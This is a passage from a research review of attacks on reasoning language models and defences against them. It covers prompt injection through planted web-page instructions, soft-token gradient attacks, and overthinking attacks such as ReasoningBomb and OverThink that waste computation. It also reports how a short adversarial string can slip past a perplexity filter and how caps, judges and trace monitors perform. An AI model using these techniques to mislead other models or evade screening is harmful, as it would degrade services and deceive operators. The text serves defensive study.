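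One attack filled the passage with examples in which the attacker's answer appeared to be right. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, because the attacker's pattern involved multiplying an answer by seven, and a model that hardly reasoned could not follow it. In another test, the model answered factual questions using a web page that contained planted instructions. Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

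The researchers also tried a white-box gradient attack. It optimises "soft tokens", which are embeddings that need not match any real token. With $a$ for the soft tokens, $x$ for the rest of the prompt, $z$ for a reasoning trace sampled from the model and $\tilde{y}$ for the wrong answer, the attacker maximises the average of

$$\log P(z, \tilde{y} \mid x, a)$$

over many problems. Ordinary users cannot submit soft tokens, so this is a test of the worst case. Longer reasoning helped on nearly all the tasks, but the attack still worked well with enough soft tokens, even when the researchers limited them to the length of normal embeddings.

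Longer reasoning improved accuracy on images that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard chatbot. It also improved accuracy on the unaltered images, so part of the gain probably came from general skill rather than resistance to attack.

Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions. A "think less" prompt shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made other attacks on it more effective, though o1-preview was much less affected. An operator could watch for unusually short traces. At all but the lowest level of requested reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, but a confusing input could have caused both the long trace and the error. Results were mixed for attempts to get around safety rules, partly because it was often unclear whether an answer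 broke them.

### What changes when the trace counts

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model's reasoning was about to end early, the program added "Wait" to extend it. When the budget ran out, the program ended the reasoning and prompted the model for its final answer.

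The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model resisted the attack.

| Where the researchers looked for a failure | Model | Shortest budget | Longest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer follows a planted instruction | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Final answer reveals a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Trace contains what the planted instruction asked for | R1-Qwen-14B | about 90% | below 20% |
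| Trace makes a harmful call to another program | Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | about 87% |

The longest budget was 8,000 tokens in the last row and 16,000 in the others. Longer reasoning helped when only the final answer was judged, as OpenAI had found, but caused more failures within the reasoning trace.

Wu and colleagues explain the second result with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a chance $p$ of being one the attacker wants, the chance that such a token appears somewhere in a trace of $L$ tokens is at least

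$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The risk is probably not constant, because a model that has started to ignore an instruction probably won't return to it. But lengthening a trace can't remove such tokens already in it, so a decline by this measure is almost inevitable.

The two studies therefore mostly measure different things and don't conflict. An attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final answer, and Wu and colleagues agree that failures in the trace matter less in that case. Those failures matter more if someone can read a secret in the trace, or if the model can call other programs while it reasons. A call takes effect even if the final answer is correct and the trace is hidden. The evidence on calls is preliminary, because the models only wrote the calls as text, with no real programs to run.

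Two later papers suggest the benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the model and the task. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust. It recommends light training on attacked data first. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning left accuracy high on standard arithmetic tests but lowered it on some tasks designed to expose this weakness. Newer models have replaced o1 and the open models in the reply, so the size of these effects may differ today.

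An operator who limits reasoning very tightly can make a model easier to mislead. QwQ-32B followed most of the planted instructions with a 100-token budget, which is far below any limit a service would normally use.

### Token caps

A token cap ends the reasoning trace after a fixed number of tokens. The operator can then return an error or make the model answer from the reasoning so far.

Suppose a service receives 100 requests. Eighty are simple questions that need 1,000 reasoning tokens each. Ten are hard but legitimate. Five of these need 8,000 tokens each, three need 14,000 and two need 24,000. The last ten are adversarial puzzles that would each make the model write 20,000 tokens. These lengths are close to the averages that Liu and colleagues measured for simple factual questions, AIME problems and ReasoningBomb puzzles.

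| Cap | Tokens spent on puzzles | Total tokens | Puzzles' share | Hard honest problems cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 410,000 | 49% | 0 of 10 |
| 16,000 | 160,000 | 354,000 | 45% | 2 of 10 |
| 8,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 33% | 5 of 10 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 25% | 10 of 10 |

The cap limits the loss per request, but it saves little unless it is low enough to cut off many legitimate problems. It also doesn't limit how many requests an attacker sends. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests adding token limits for each user or session, adjusted for the estimated complexity of the questions.

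Liu and colleagues tested caps in their server experiment. The next table shows what happened when ReasoningBomb puzzles made up 10% of the requests.

| Cap on the response | Puzzles' share of computing time | Ordinary requests per minute, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 |

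The attack reduced the number of ordinary requests answered per minute by 28.5% with the lowest token cap and 49.8% with the highest. The puzzles replaced a tenth of the ordinary requests, so that number would have fallen by about 10% even if the puzzles had taken no more computation than the requests they replaced. The ordinary requests were all simple factual questions, so the experiment does not show how often a low cap would stop the model from answering hard questions correctly. Liu and colleagues argue that this risk often makes low caps impractical, and that operators frequently allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

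Gu and colleagues point out that a cap, unlike a detector, works without recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot get past it with fluent wording. However, it also restricts honest users whose questions need more than the cap allows. An attacker can still overload a system with many stages while staying below the cap at each one.

More flexible limits are meant to reduce the harm to honest users. Gu and colleagues report that PD3F, which schedules requests by expected resource use and ends excessive outputs early, raised the capacity available under attack by up to 500%. Another method, Conformal Thinking, stops the reasoning when a statistical rule indicates that the model is confident enough or that more reasoning is unlikely to help. Its guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, which an attacker might violate by choosing unusual questions.

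### Screening questions and documents

Greedy coordinate gradient search often produces strings of tokens that no person would write. A filter can look for them by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

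Because the formula averages over the whole text, a filter can miss a short attack in a long question. Suppose the logarithms average −3 over 90 ordinary tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding ten strange tokens with an average of −10 brings the overall average to −3.7 and the perplexity to about 40. A filter that allows values up to 50 would miss them, although those ten tokens have a perplexity of about 22,000 when scored alone.

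Liu and colleagues tested defences for Qwen3-32B against attacks including Engorgio, which uses gradients to find text that makes a model less likely to stop writing. They used a perplexity filter together with GPT-4o, which judged whether each question was an attempt to waste computation and also judged the first 2,000 tokens of each response. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the simple factual questions, so it could not flag any of those.

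| Questions | Average output, tokens | Question flagged | Response flagged | Either flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problems | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The screening caught every Engorgio prompt, but Engorgio had not worked on this model. Its prompts produced shorter outputs than simple factual questions did, so the result is weak evidence that screening would catch a successful gradient attack. Liu and colleagues expect such a filter to catch Si and colleagues' optimised tokens easily, but did not include those tokens in this test.

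GPT-4o, acting as the judge, let ReasoningBomb's fluent puzzles through almost as often as genuine competition problems. This is partly because it was instructed to treat puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal. Stricter instructions might catch more attacks but would probably block more legitimate questions too. A newer model might also be a better judge.

When the attack is in a retrieved document, the defender can clean the document first. Kumar and colleagues describe two ways to do this with another language model. One keeps only the passages relevant to the user's question, and the other paraphrases the text. The relevance filter suits unrelated puzzles like those used in OverThink, but it may not remove a contradiction about the subject of the question, as in CODE. Paraphrasing can break up a string of optimised tokens, but it may preserve a puzzle's meaning and therefore the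 extra reasoning it causes. Zaremba and colleagues cite earlier findings that paraphrasing can also make a model's answers worse.

### Stopping or correcting a runaway trace

Another defence monitors the reasoning as the model produces it. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) uses a second language model to check each paragraph of the trace for nine kinds of error, including repeated reasoning and drifting from the question. If the second model finds an error, the defence stops the first model.

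The researchers tested two small reasoning models on 100 common-sense questions, with GPT-4o as the monitor. They attacked the models with OverThink and with Deadlock, which optimises embeddings to trap a model in repetition. The table shows reasoning tokens as a multiple of the number used without an attack.

| Model and attack | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
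| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

A multiple below 1 means the monitor usually stopped the model before it would have finished reasoning. This saves tokens, but a user whose honest question led to a poisoned document may get no answer. The operator could remove the document and try again, which would use some of the saved tokens. The token counts also leave out the monitor's own work, which includes rereading the earlier steps each time.

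The monitor wrongly flagged only 1.04% of 193 correct solutions to mathematics problems. But that test used Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor instead of GPT-4o, so the low false-alarm rate and the large savings were measured with different monitors. The solutions may also have been easier to judge than a reasoning model's long, hesitant trace on a hard problem.

In one case, the defence made the delay worse, raising the total time from 41.9 to 50.1 seconds. The program detected new steps by looking for blank lines, but Phi-4-mini-reasoning got stuck in a loop that contained none, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step. Checking after a fixed number of tokens would avoid this.

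Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, try to correct the model instead of stopping it. Their method, RADAR, measures what share of the model's attention goes to the question rather than to the model's own text, and how similarly the model spreads its attention over the words that appear in both. A small classifier uses these measurements and the length of the trace so far to predict whether the trace will end in a direct answer, useful reflection, excessive reflection or endless repetition. If it confidently predicts either of the last two, RADAR shifts the attention back towards its normal pattern.

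| Model | Runs that ended in a loop | Accuracy on honest questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.0% → 40.0% | 66.4% → 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40.8% → 24.8% | 72.8% → 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.4% → 18.4% | 71.2% → 76.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.8% → 26.4% | 65.6% → 69.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.8% → 26.4% | 61.6% → 72.0% |

The method lowered the average share of attacked runs that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2% without clearly reducing accuracy. When successful attacks used questions with missing information, the classifier's estimate of trouble passed 50% after about 450 tokens on average, well before repetition began at about 4,450.

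RADAR can detect some fluent attacks, such as questions with missing information, which are written in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on puzzles like ReasoningBomb's, where a long trace may consist of real progress and resemble the trace for a benign question. The benign questions in their tests were also fairly easy, with average outputs of about 1,200 to 2,100 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of RADAR's accuracy on problems that need 10,000 tokens or more.

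### Training or asking for shorter traces

Developers can also make a model reason more briefly on every question. Gu and colleagues describe CoT-Valve, which finds a direction in the model's weights that controls the length of its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it shortened reasoning traces from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Telling a model to be concise shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics.

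These methods were designed to save money on ordinary questions, and neither sets a maximum length. A model may exceed the requested length, and an attacker who writes the prompt can remove or contradict the request. Training is harder to override, but a model that writes 225 tokens on a school problem may still write thousands on a puzzle chosen to prolong its reasoning. Gu and colleagues conclude that these methods still have to be tested against attacks such as OverThink and ReasoningBomb.
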